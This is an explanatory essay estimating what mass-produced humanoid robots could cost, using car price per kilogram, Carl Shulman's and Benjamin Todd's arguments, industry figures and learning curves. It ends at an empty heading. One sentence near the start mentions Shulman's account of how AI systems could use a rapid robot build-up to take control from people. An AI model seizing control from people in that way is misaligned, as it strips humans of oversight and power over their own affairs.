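# Car price per kilogram as a guide to the cost of mass-produced robots

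## What Carl Shulman argued about cars and robots

A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human shape and size, and usually walks on two legs. At the start of 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the cost of humanoid robots at about $100,000 each and world output at perhaps 10,000 a year. How far that cost could fall matters a good deal for forecasts about advanced AI, because software needs a machine to lift, carry or assemble anything.

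Cars offer a rough guide to the cost of mass-produced robots because they are heavy machines full of motors, wiring and electronics, and manufacturers make tens of millions of them a year at prices many households can pay. A 1,500 kg car that sells for $30,000 costs $20 per kilogram. At that rate, an 80 kg robot, about the weight of an adult, would cost $1,600.

This way of thinking about robots owes a lot to Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who trained in philosophy and law and has spent about twenty years working out what an economy run by AI would look like. He compared cars with robots in June 2023, in a long conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The first half is Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman wanted to know how quickly AI running on servers could turn into industrial and military power. In the second half, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he includes a fast build-up of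 robots in his account of how AI systems could take control from people.

### The premise

Shulman's argument starts from a world where AI already matches or exceeds people at mental work and anyone with enough chips can run millions of copies of it. He expects software to reach this level before machinery does, because a better program improves every existing chip at once, while better machines have to be built first. There would therefore be a period with plenty of AI to do mental work but very few robots for it to control.

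Shulman told Patel that wheels can replace legs in many jobs, but that robot hands are scarce and expensive. They are expensive partly because manufacturers make them in very small runs, and the runs are small partly because nobody has the software to use the hands well. He assumes that excellent control software is available. Good robot hands would then be worth buying in quantity, and long production runs would bring down their cost.

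All of this depends on robots becoming skilled enough to be in high demand. If they stay clumsy, carmakers have no reason to switch to making them. Todd, who set out a version of the same argument in 2025, applies his estimate only to robots that can truly take over human jobs, and he expects weaker demand for anything less.

### From 60 million cars to a billion robots

Shulman began by noting that the robot industry is small. He said it made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year (mostly the mechanical arms that weld, lift and paint in factories). He put the price of some of the nicer ones at about $50,000 and the industry's revenue at tens of billions of dollars. Those figures have held up fairly well. *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counted 542,000 installations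 in 2024. IFR (2026) reported an 11% rise the following year, which would be about 600,000. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 2024 count gives about $31,000 per robot, so $50,000 is a fair price for a better machine but too high for an average one.

The car industry is far larger. Shulman put it at over 60 million cars a year and over $2 trillion in revenue. He proposed re-equipping existing factories, and where needed their suppliers, to make a different product. As a precedent, he cited American industry's switch to military production in the Second World War, which took several years and was done without AI.

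Shulman then estimated robot output by weight. He argued that if the converted car industry produced about the same mass of machinery as it does now, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He did not spell out the multiplication, but 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 billion kg, which is 90 kg for each of a billion robots.

Todd did the same calculation with different inputs. He multiplied 90 million cars by 1,500 kg to get 135 billion kg, divided by 80 kg per robot, and assumed that only half of the capacity would carry over to robots. That gives about 840 million robots, which he rounded to a billion. He thought the industry might reach that level in under five years.

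Shulman addressed money in one sentence, saying that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but that an AI-run industry would also eliminate most of the wage bill. He reasoned that most wages pay for skill and education, and only a small part pays for moving one's hands. He did not estimate what share of a car's cost is wages, so the size of this saving is unclear.

Shulman argued that until the robots arrive, people would do the physical work under AI direction. Even in a modern factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do next, and in his scenario the AI takes over both tasks. A person with no training wears a headset connected to a smartphone, and the AI watches through the camera and talks them through each movement. Office workers who have lost their jobs could do this, as could people in poor countries who now earn very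 little. He thought this could raise the output of many of the world's workers five or ten times, ignoring the delay in supplying them with tools. In his account, the new robots would be doing more physical work than people in less than a year.

Shulman argued that a robot could become about as cheap per kilogram as a car, and that converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year. Either claim could be true without the other. New factories built over decades might bring robots down to car-like prices without any car plants being converted. Or converted plants might produce hundreds of millions of robots that still cost $10,000 each because some parts stay expensive.

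Both claims assume that a kilogram of robot takes about as much factory effort as a kilogram of car. If it took five times as much, the same plants would make 200 million robots a year instead of a billion. The $1,600 robot would cost $8,000 if price rose in proportion to effort.

When Todd shared his essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *How quickly could robots scale up*, he said it held little that was new for people who had followed Shulman for years. One commenter said that estimates by weight need a large adjustment because a robot has more different motors and joints than a car. Another added that a robot's parts are more densely packed and would need more machine time. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement, but Todd accepted a factor of two as reasonable. He also suggested that lighter parts might be easier to make.

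### Where the dollar figure comes from

Shulman did not give a price per kilogram when he compared cars with robots. The range of roughly $10 to $20 per kilogram is inferred from industry totals, including the ones he cited, so quoting it as his would be inaccurate.

Revenue of $2 trillion spread over 60 million cars is about $33,000 per car, or $22 per kilogram if the average car weighs 1.5 tonnes. However, 60 million is somewhat low if the revenue also covers vans and trucks. Spread over 90 million vehicles, the same revenue is about $22,000 per vehicle, or $15 per kilogram.

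Newer totals give about the same price, $20 per kilogram. The International Energy Agency (IEA) values the world car market at around $2.9 trillion a year. *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, puts world production in 2025 at 96.4 million vehicles.

| Revenue | Vehicles a year | Average per vehicle | Price per kg at 1.5 tonnes | 80 kg robot at that rate |
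|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 60 million | $33,300 | $22 | $1,780 |
| $2 trillion | 90 million | $22,200 | $15 | $1,190 |
| $2.9 trillion | 96.4 million | $30,100 | $20 | $1,600 |

These numbers are crude. The last row divides the value of the car market by a count that includes trucks and buses, which lowers the result. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what buyers pay, since carmakers earn money from spare parts and loans, and dealers add a margin. The totals all come out above $10 per kilogram, but the range starts there to include cheap cars, such as a 1.5-tonne car at $15,000. The range is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it implies a price of $800 to $1,600 for an 80 kg robot.

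A different calculation, using Shulman's own figures, gives a similar amount. If an industry with $2 trillion in revenue switched to making a billion robots and its revenue stayed the same, each robot would sell for $2,000.

The range is harder to reconcile with his remark that cars are worth only "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots. At $22 per kilogram, the rate for cars, a $50,000 robot would weigh more than two tonnes. Some factory arms are very heavy, so the remark is plausible if he meant such machines, but it does not fit a human-sized robot. An 80 kg robot at $50,000 costs $625 per kilogram, about 28 times the rate for cars.

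### The $5,000 robot and the cost of hurrying

Later in the conversation with Patel, Shulman suggested his own figure for the cost of a robot, which is higher than $1,600. He said that larger scale, better designs and the replacement of human mental labour could cut costs tenfold or more, so a machine that now costs $50,000 might cost about $5,000. For an 80 kg robot, that is around $62 per kilogram, or three to six times what cars cost per kilogram. He based the $5,000 figure on a guess about how far today's price could fall and did not use the robot's weight.

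Todd's estimate is lower. He assumes that a car costs roughly $10,000 to manufacture and that a humanoid uses about 10% of the materials, which gives $1,000. He then doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay difficult to make. This is the manufacturing cost, so buyers would pay more.

Shulman qualified his $5,000 figure because he thought capital costs could rise tenfold in an economy trying to double its whole industrial base in one year. A company normally builds a factory to last about ten years and charges a fraction of its cost to each year's output. An economy growing that fast would have to build an entire factory just for that year's robots.

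As an illustration, if a factory costs $1 billion and makes a million robots a year, spreading that cost over ten years of production adds $100 to the cost of each robot. Spreading it over only the first year's production adds $1,000.

Shulman judged that the savings would offset the penalty, which would leave the effective cost during the rush near today's $50,000. He still expected the stock of robots to double in under a year, because each one would do work worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A car-like price therefore fits a mature industry that can use its factories for a decade, and is a poor guide to what robots would cost during an all-out expansion. Converting car plants would help somewhat, because the buildings and some of the equipment are already paid for, but manufacturers would still have to recover the cost of new tooling quickly.

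### Payback times, and whether capable robots can exist

A year later, in June 2024, Shulman returned to the subject in an interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. This time he put the price of industrial robots at $50,000 to $100,000. He said one robot with good enough control software could replace several factory workers. With the improvements he expects from a much larger industry, it would pay for itself in well under a year.

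A factory worker who earns $50,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work makes $25 an hour. At that rate, a robot that did the same work at the same speed for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce about $219,000 worth of labor a year. A $50,000 robot would pay for itself in under three months, and a $100,000 robot in under six. Maintenance and downtime would lengthen those periods, while replacing more than one worker would shorten them.

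The case for mass demand does not depend on robots becoming as cheap as cars, because a capable robot would be a bargain at $100,000. A car-like price would make more uses worthwhile once robots have taken the most valuable jobs and the going rate for physical work has dropped. Shulman warned Patel that financial returns and physical growth would diverge in this scenario. His preferred measure was how long a set of robots, computers and factories takes to produce an equal set.

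Wiblin also asked him about economists who doubt that AI could speed up growth this much. Many of them rely on the Baumol effect, in which some parts of an economy become vastly more productive, and the parts that don't come to make up most of the economy and hold back overall growth. One version of the argument amounts to denying that capable robots can exist. If AI never gets a dexterous body, plumbing, carpentry and unloading trucks remain human work, and the number of human workers limits the rest of the economy.

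Shulman conceded to 80,000 Hours that without robots, the economy would eventually reach a point where every human worker was serving as hands for an AI. But he thought it would grow enormously before then, because most wages do not pay for physical motion. He also saw no reason for robots to remain unavailable forever, given past improvements, the limits of physics, and the example of animals. He thought a human appearance hardly matters for robots in mining, energy or manufacturing.

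Shulman pointed out that fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a matter of weeks, so small bodies with working nervous systems can copy themselves fast. This is a decent answer to somebody who thinks comparable machines are impossible, but it gives much less support to the claim about cost, because a factory may still be unable to make precise gears and durable fingers for a few dollars apiece. Shulman seems to have recognised the better objection, which concerns payback times. He said a sceptic should try to show that manufacturing is already close to its limits, so that the machinery needs a year, or perhaps two or four, to reproduce itself. He thought this would be a difficult case to make, but allowed that economics alone does not settle it.

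## What price per kilogram shows for cars and other machines

The range of $10 to $20 per kilogram is an average for the whole car industry, and individual cars vary more widely. BYD's Seagull, a small electric hatchback, sells for about $10,000 in China and weighs about 1.2 tonnes, or roughly $8 per kilogram. The average new vehicle in the United States sold for $49,855 in July 2026, according to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in July as Incentives Decline* (2026). Americans buy a lot of pickups and large SUVs, so the average vehicle probably weighs about two tonnes, which would make the price about $25 per kilogram. It would have to weigh almost 2.5 tonnes to bring the price down to $20 per kilogram.

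Smaller American cars are close to the top of the range. The average subcompact SUV sold for $31,113 in June, according to Kelley Blue Book's *As Buyers Gravitate Toward More Affordable Segments, Industry-Wide Vehicle Prices Hold Steady* (2026). At 1.5 tonnes, that is $21 per kilogram.

The table below compares cars with other machines. The two American averages come from Kelley Blue Book. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the price of the four-legged robot. The photocopier price comes from a commenter on Todd's LessWrong post, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. The price of the industrial arm is the average implied by the robot industry's own totals. The other prices and all the weights are round numbers for an ordinary machine of each kind, so a row could easily be wrong by half.

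| Machine | Price | Weight | Price per kg | 80 kg at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Chinese electric hatchback | $10,000 | 1,200 kg | $8 | $670 |
| Compact saloon | $23,000 | 1,350 kg | $17 | $1,360 |
| Subcompact SUV, US average | $31,113 | 1,500 kg | $21 | $1,660 |
| New vehicle, US average | $49,855 | 2,000 kg | $25 | $1,990 |
| Luxury saloon | $110,000 | 2,200 kg | $50 | $4,000 |
| Washing machine | $700 | 70 kg | $10 | $800 |
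| Commuter motorcycle, India | $1,000 | 110 kg | $9 | $730 |
| Mid-size motorcycle, US | $8,000 | 200 kg | $40 | $3,200 |
| Industrial robot arm | $31,000 | 250 to 1,000 kg | $31 to $124 | $2,480 to $9,920 |
| Robot vacuum | $300 | 4 kg | $75 | $6,000 |
| Office photocopier | $10,000 | 120 kg | $83 | $6,670 |
| Four-legged robot, entry-level | $1,600 | 15 kg | $107 | $8,530 |
| Laptop | $1,000 | 1.5 kg | $667 | $53,300 |

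The range of $10 to $20 per kilogram fits ordinary small and mid-size cars fairly well. It is too high for the cheapest Chinese models and too low for American pickups and luxury vehicles. Washing machines and basic motorcycles also sell for about $10 per kilogram, so cars are not unusually cheap for their weight.

All of these are sale prices, and manufacturing costs are lower. Todd's figure of about $10,000 to manufacture a car is less than $7 per kilogram for a 1,500 kg car. That is roughly what a Seagull sells for, so it is probably too low for an average car. The gap between cost and price also differs between products. For most machines it covers development, marketing, delivery and a dealer's margin as well as profit, although the University of Cambridge's *Property Information*, a teaching page on materials, treats the whole gap as profit. A luxury saloon costs three times as much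 per kilogram as a compact one partly because buyers will pay more for the brand.

### Robots that manufacturers already make in volume

None of the robots in the table sells for as little per kilogram as an ordinary car, although the heaviest factory arms come close. Low output explains some of the difference. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, compared with almost 100 million cars, trucks and buses.

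Low output does not explain the price of robot vacuums. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuums. That is about 400 times the output of four-legged robots, yet a vacuum costs only about 30% less per kilogram than a four-legged robot.

Multiplying a 4 kg robot vacuum's price per kilogram by 80 probably overestimates the price of an 80 kg robot. Even the vacuum needs a processor, a battery, sensors, a charger and a shipping box, and the larger robot would not need twenty times as much of all that.

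The price of four-legged robots may still fall a lot, because output has been doubling about every ten months. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers have already undercut Boston Dynamics, the best-known American maker, by more than 90%. Two machines of the same general design can therefore differ tenfold in price, far more than their weights could account for. The cheapest model available costs $1,600, but much of the demand comes from inspection and security work, where customers probably pay for better models.

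### Why weight predicts cost only among similar machines

Weight-based costing is one of the quick methods engineers use to estimate cost from a single characteristic of a product (Ehrlenspiel, Kiewert and Lindemann, *Cost-Efficient Design*, 2007). The engineer divides the manufacturing cost of a similar existing part by its weight, then multiplies the result by the weight of the new part. One of the book's examples is a bearing pedestal (the block that supports a rotating shaft), welded in a batch of one. A pedestal cast in batches of thousands would need a different cost per kilogram.

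The reason is easier to see with manufacturing cost split into its main elements, as the University of Cambridge does in its teaching material on manufacturing processes. In simplified form:

**Cost per unit = material + (tooling cost ÷ number of units) + (hourly running cost ÷ units per hour)**

Weight directly affects only the first term. The second depends mostly on the size of the production run, and the third on how long each unit takes to make.

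A worked example in *Materials Selection in Mechanical Design* (Ashby, 2011) shows how much the other two terms, tooling and overheads, can matter. It compares two ways of moulding a fan, which weighs the same either way. The material in each fan costs 1 unit, and overheads are 20 units an hour. Compression moulding produces 30 fans an hour, so the overhead is 0.67 units per fan. Injection moulding produces 150 an hour, which cuts the overhead to 0.13 units per fan, but the tooling costs 10,000 units instead of 2,000. Injection moulding is cheaper for runs of more than about 10,000 fans.

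Family cars need similar materials, processes and factory time per kilogram, so weight is a decent guide to how their costs compare. Weight is a poor guide for products made by very different processes. Ashby notes that a contact lens costs about 100,000 times as much per kilogram as a glass bottle, even though both are made of almost the same glass. He uses price per kilogram to compare products from buildings to heart valves, but calls the measure crude and warns against reading too much into it.

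Much of a car's weight is in body panels, castings, glass and seats. A press can stamp a large steel panel in seconds. For its weight, a robot has much less of this simple bulk and many more precise moving parts. Each joint needs an actuator, the motorised unit that moves it. Most actuators contain a reducer, precision gearing that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. According to Denain and Rivière, a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, with tolerances of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Machining and inspecting gears to that standard takes time, even when they weigh only a few hundred grams. Electronics raise the price further, which is why a laptop costs more than $600 per kilogram.

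Price per kilogram also makes a lighter machine look worse. Suppose a company cuts the weight of a $4,000 robot from 80 kg to 60 kg without changing its price. Its price per kilogram rises from $50 to $67, even though the robot is better.

Low weight is worth paying for in parts that move. According to the National Academies' *Integration of Materials Systems and Structures Development*, saving a pound on an aircraft's turbine disk can be worth ten times as much as saving a pound on its fuselage, because a lighter engine allows a lighter wing. Similarly, a lighter robot hand needs a smaller motor at the elbow, and these two lighter parts need a smaller motor at the shoulder. A good robot may therefore cost more per kilogram than a bad one.

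### What the materials cost

Materials set a lower limit on the price. Ashby estimates that they make up around 25% of the price of a family car. For a car that sells for $10 to $20 per kilogram, that is $2.50 to $5 of materials per kilogram. An 80 kg robot with the same mix would contain $200 to $400 of materials.

A real robot would probably need a more expensive mix of materials. It has more copper and magnets for its weight than a petrol car, and designers often choose aluminium over steel to save weight. Ashby prices the common materials of manufacturing and construction at $0.05 to $20 per kilogram, with concrete near the bottom and titanium alloys near the top. Those prices are at least fifteen years old, but they show how much the choice of material matters. At $20 per kilogram, the materials for an 80 kg robot would cost $1,600 before shaping or assembly. A robot can sell for a car-like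 price only if it is made mostly of fairly ordinary materials.

Materials seem to account for little of the price of today's robots. Ashby puts materials at less than 10% of the price of products that sell for well above the price of common materials. On that basis, a four-legged robot priced at $107 per kilogram contains less than $11 of materials per kilogram. Most of the rest pays for processing, electronics, development and margins, all of which mass production can reduce.

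Some small parts do become very cheap when made in large numbers. In another of Ashby's examples, the ceramic insulator in a spark plug weighs 50 grams and has to be accurate to 0.3 mm. Once a factory makes more than about 10,000 of them, each costs only about twice as much as its material.

Robot gears need far greater accuracy than that, so ball bearings, which also need great precision, as well as hardened surfaces, are a better precedent. Ashby observes that manufacturers can justify very expensive dedicated equipment for bearings because they make enormous numbers of them to the same basic shape. Robot joints could benefit in the same way if the industry settled on a few standard designs.

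### How much more work a kilogram of robot needs

The factor of two that Todd accepted came from a commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, who argued that humanoids are especially difficult because they have more joints than other robots and must balance. Balancing requires better components and lighter, more expensive materials. The commenter suggested assuming that robot materials need about twice as much processing as car materials overall, and ten times as much for small fractions of the weight.

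Todd did not think this adjustment would change his conclusion, because he was only estimating the order of magnitude. He added that many robots would weigh less than 100 kg and that some would not be humanoid.

Two may be too low, judging by the commenter's own numbers. If the difficult parts of the robot need ten times the processing and the rest needs no more than a car, the average reaches two when the difficult parts make up one ninth of the weight, or about 9 kg of an 80 kg robot. With 20 to 40 major joints, the actuators alone could easily weigh more than that. If the difficult parts weighed 30 kg, the average would be 4.4.

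Todd's estimate already allows for a robot to cost more than twice as much per kilogram as a car, though he does not present it that way. His $2,000 robot costs $25 per kilogram to manufacture, nearly four times as much as his $10,000 car. He doubled the cost to allow for fine movement, and he had already allowed the robot 10% of a car's materials, although it weighs only about 5% as much.

A reader who replied to Todd's essay thought cars were the wrong comparison and pointed instead to surgical robots and the chambers used in chipmaking, which combine many small moving parts with tight tolerances and can cost millions of dollars. The reader added that each humanoid would need careful calibration, and expected humanoids to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* thought cars were a good comparison, because cars and humanoids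 both contain batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and their tolerances seem similar. The commenter added that making robots would not require a clean room or the giant casting presses that some carmakers use.

Surgical robots and chipmaking chambers are expensive partly because companies sell few of them, which makes them a poor guide to a machine that sells in the millions. The office photocopier is a better guide because it is a mature product full of motors, sensors and electronics. It costs $83 per kilogram, about four times the top of the usual range for cars.

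Doubling the range for cars gives $20 to $40 per kilogram, or $1,600 to $3,200 for an 80 kg robot. Among the robots in the table, only the heavier factory arms sell at prices that low per kilogram, and a typical arm has only six joints and a lot of cast metal. The vacuum, the photocopier and the four-legged robot cost $75 to $107 per kilogram, which would make an 80 kg robot $6,000 to $8,500. Multiplying the top of the car range by about five therefore fits these machines better than doubling it. Todd's defence holds if the starting point is $1,600, since $8,500 is within an order of magnitude of that, but it does not hold if the starting point is $800.

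Counting joints gives a lower figure. A typical four-legged robot has 12 motorised joints, so the $1,600 model costs about $133 per joint. At that rate, a humanoid with 20 to 40 joints would cost roughly $2,700 to $5,300. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because the joints of an 80 kg robot must carry much more weight than those of a 15 kg one.

A fivefold difference in price per kilogram would not necessarily mean that converted car plants could make only a fifth as many robots. Part of the price of a photocopier or a four-legged robot pays for chips, software and marketing, which take up no space on an assembly line. Robots could therefore need less than five times as much factory time per kilogram, or more if a shortage of precision machining turned out to be the main limit.

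## What humanoid robots cost now and how fast the cost could fall

Humanoid robots sell for about $4,000 to almost $100,000. Unitree, a Chinese company, makes some of the cheapest. It cut the starting price of its small R1 model to 29,900 yuan (about $4,350) in June, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Full-size robots for factories cost far more. UBTech, another Chinese maker, earned $87.6 million in revenue from 921 of them in the first half of 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). That is about $95,000 each, including some services.

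Starting prices can mislead because many customers buy a better version, so company accounts are more useful. Unitree (2026) reported in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that it sold 3,551 humanoids in the first nine months of 2025, at an average of 167,600 yuan, or about $23,000. Its best-selling model was the mid-size G1. Collectivescape's blog post *How China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics (2026 Update)* (2026) gives the G1's weight as 35 kg and its price as $16,000. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, put the price at $27,300 before tax, but had heard of deals well under $20,000.

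1X's household robot NEO went on sale for $20,000 in October 2025. Elon Musk has given a target price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Tesla's Optimus. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market* estimates that the latest version, Optimus V3, costs more than $60,000 to manufacture in the second half of 2026. Figure and Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, have supplied their humanoids to companies under contract, without a public list price.

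| Robot | Price | Kind of figure | Weight | Per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | $4,350 | listed | 25 kg | $174 |
| Unitree G1, basic version | $16,000 | listed | 35 kg | $457 |
| Unitree G1 | $27,300 | estimated | 35 kg | $780 |
| Unitree humanoids, 2025 average | $23,000 | paid | 35 kg | $657 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | listed | 30 kg | $667 |
| UBTech full-size humanoids | $95,000 | paid, with services | 75 kg | $1,270 |
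| Tesla Optimus | $20,000 to $30,000 | targeted | 60 kg | $333 to $500 |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | over $60,000 | estimated manufacturing cost | 60 kg | over $1,000 |

The weights are approximate, except for the G1's. Per kilogram, even the R1 costs almost nine times as much as a car at $20 per kilogram, and UBTech's robots cost more than 60 times as much as the car.

The cheap robots are also much less capable than a human worker. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a G1 can carry 5 kg with its arms bent for 10 to 15 minutes before it has to cool down. An early G1 could manage 2 or 3 kg for a few minutes and then needed about half an hour to recover. Todd and Shulman are interested in robots that can take over human jobs, and nobody sells such a robot.

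Unitree earned a gross margin of 63% on its humanoids in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves a manufacturing cost of about 62,000 yuan, or $8,600, per robot. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the design of Unitree's G1, talked to manufacturers of every component, checked prices with buyers and sellers, and put the parts at $8,976 in June 2026. Unitree's figure also covers labor and factory overheads, so the parts estimate may be a little high, but both come to roughly $250 per kilogram.

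### What the money pays for

Actuators are the largest expense. Knuhtsen and colleagues put them at 50% to 70% of a humanoid's parts cost, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* at 40% to 60%. Hands are expensive for their size. Counterpoint Research estimates that the new hands on Optimus V3 account for nearly 20% of its parts cost. If parts make up most of the $60,000, a pair of hands costs around $10,000.

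The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an older version of Optimus, Gen 2, cost about $55,000, a widely repeated figure that it reached by pricing each component. The battery accounts for only $300 of that, or 0.54%, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*.

The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts that the cost of parts for an advanced humanoid weighing 65 to 80 kg will fall sharply, to $11,000 by 2035. That includes $4,000 for actuators, $1,400 for hands and $5,600 for everything else, including the computer, cameras, battery and frame. The robot would sell for $20,000 to $30,000. These figures come from interviews and a market model, but they are useful because they assume large-scale production. The report's optimistic total of $165 billion for these parts implies about 15 million advanced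 robots a year.

Car production has already made some of these parts cheap. Roland Berger considers car batteries directly transferable to humanoids, and car-grade connectors are also mature. But the battery is a small part of a humanoid's cost, whereas in an electric car it made up around 30% to 40% of the parts cost, at least until recently, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Cheaper batteries have therefore lowered the cost of electric cars far more than they can lower the cost of robots. Cars also contain dozens of small motors, but a motor that raises a window does not need precise gears or a force sensor.

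Better design can cut the cost of actuators even if production volume stays the same. Many humanoids use strain-wave reducers, which multiply a small motor's force 30 times or more by flexing a thin metal gear. Making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment. Unitree instead uses a larger motor and a simple gearbox, usually with a ratio below 20 to 1, whose gears suppliers can cut on common machines. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that this kind of actuator is up to 80% cheaper. However, the motor has to produce more of the force itself, which is why Unitree's G1 overheats.

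Several of a robot's costs have little to do with its weight. A 35 kg robot needs nearly as much computing power and as many cameras as an 80 kg one to do the same job, and its software costs just as much to develop. Hands weigh only a few kilograms but need many tiny joints. Roland Berger's entry-level robot weighs about half as much as its advanced one, but the entry-level robot's hands cost less than a quarter as much because they do less.

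Wages are a small part of the cost of assembling a robot. Direct labor made up 8% of the cost of Unitree's products in the first nine months of 2025, and materials made up 80%. Most of those materials are finished components, since metals and other basic materials were only 1% of purchases. If AI eliminated wages in Unitree's own factory, as Shulman imagines, the saving would be modest. Most of the possible saving is at the suppliers, whose prices include their own wages, machine time and profit.

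Production methods have plenty of room to get cheaper. Unitree made almost 25,000 robots in those nine months, most of them four-legged, with machinery and equipment that originally cost it about $1.4 million. A carmaker can spend more than that on a single press. Unitree pays other companies to do much of the machining and moulding, and those companies would have good reason to buy dedicated equipment if orders rose a hundredfold.

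### How far a learning curve could cut the cost

Todd estimated future costs with a learning curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is:

**Unit cost = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)^(number of doublings)**

Todd began with a $100,000 robot and output of 10,000 a year. He assumed the cost would fall 20% each time production doubled, which is about the rate for solar energy and within the 5% to 40% range of estimates for other industries. Increasing production a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, and ten successive 20% cuts reduce the cost to about $10,700, which he rounded to $10,000. He used annual output instead of the cumulative total, but this makes little difference while production is growing quickly, because both double at about the same rate.

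The result depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in cost per doubling. At 5% per doubling, the robot would cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost about $600. The table below uses a narrower range of rates and shows how many robots manufacturers would have to make before one cost $1,600, the top of the car-like range for an 80 kg robot. One column starts at $100,000 after 10,000 robots, and the other at $20,000 after 20,000 robots.

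| Fall per doubling | $100,000 robot after ten doublings | Total output to reach $1,600, starting at $100,000 | Total output to reach $1,600, starting at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34,900 | 6.5 million billion | 330 billion |
| 15% | $19,700 | 460 billion | 950 million |
| 20% | $10,700 | 3.8 billion | 51 million |
| 25% | $5,600 | 210 million | 8.8 million |

At 20%, the starting point changes the amount of production needed to reach a car-like price by a factor of about 75. If the right starting point is $100,000, the industry would reach that price only after almost four years of making a billion robots a year, and early buyers would have to pay much more. If it is $20,000, the industry could reach it after a few years of production at the scale Roland Berger has in mind.

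Starting from the lower price of about $20,000 understates how far costs must fall, though, because the humanoids that sell for that today weigh only 30 to 35 kg. At a car's price per kilogram, a 35 kg robot would cost $350 to $700. If costs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, getting from $20,000 to $700 would take about 670 million robots.

Unitree's accounts allow a rough check on the 20%. Its average manufacturing cost per humanoid fell by 24% between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, from 82,000 yuan to 62,000. Its cumulative humanoid sales rose from 415 to 3,966, which is more than three doublings, so the cost fell by only about 8% per doubling. But the humanoids share components with Unitree's four-legged robots, which it has made in much larger numbers. Combined sales of both kinds since the start of 2022 rose from about 13,000 to 35,000, and on that count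 the cost fell by 18% per doubling.

Both results are probably too high as measures of learning, because Unitree was also shifting from its full-size H1 to the smaller, cheaper G1. The four-legged robots have a longer record. Their average manufacturing cost fell from about 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in 2025, or about 15% for each doubling of total sales counted from the start of 2022. Changes in the mix of models affect this rate too, and leaving out earlier sales makes it look lower than it was. A 20% fall per doubling therefore looks somewhat optimistic for robots.

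Sale prices are a worse guide than manufacturing costs to how fast robots could become cheaper to make. Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 36% while its manufacturing cost fell by 24%, because the company also accepted a lower margin. The price of its cheapest four-legged robot fell from $45,000 in 2018 to between $1,600 and $2,800 today, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the 2018 machine was for university laboratories and today's is a consumer product.

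A single learning rate for the whole robot also does not account for differences between its parts. The industry has made few robot hands, so the first ten million robots would multiply the cumulative output of hands many times over. The same robots would hardly change the cumulative output of camera sensors or battery cells, which other industries already buy in enormous numbers. Those parts will get cheaper regardless of how many robots are built. If they cost $1,000 per robot, the joints, hands, frame and assembly of a $1,600 robot can cost only $600 in total.

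How soon costs fall depends on how quickly output grows. Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and may ship 60,000 in the full year, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Roland Berger puts production in 2025 at 16,000. If output kept growing almost fourfold every year, cumulative output would pass ten million, the total after Todd's ten doublings, around 2030.

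TechNode forecasts much slower growth, with 500,000 shipments in 2030, which implies a cumulative total of a little over a million. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, the $100,000 robot would cost about $22,000 by then, and the $20,000 robot about $5,400.

### Counting a robot's light weight twice

Todd got from $10,000 to his $2,000 robot by making a further tenfold cut for the robot's smaller share of materials, then doubling the result. The extra cut probably counts the same saving twice. The $100,000 robot he started with was already light, so its price already reflected the small amount of metal in it, and so did the $10,000 he reached by applying the learning curve. The $10,000 figure matched the cost of a car by coincidence, and the match does not mean that the robot contains a car's worth of materials for designers to remove.

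Todd's comparison of materials makes more sense as a separate estimate, based on the cost of a car rather than the learning curve. The learning curve gives $10,000 and the car comparison gives $2,000. Both can be right if they describe different stages of the industry, since Todd only said that the lower cost was plausible "eventually". If the cost fell 20% with each doubling of total production, his $100,000 robot would reach $2,000 after about 1.9 billion units.

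Roland Berger's forecast is closer to the $10,000 estimate. It puts the cost of parts at $11,000 in a year when manufacturers make about 15 million advanced robots, which is roughly where Todd's curve would be after ten doublings. Someone who expects $2,000 at that volume needs a reason to think actuators and hands will fall in cost much faster than robots have so far.

### Cost per working hour

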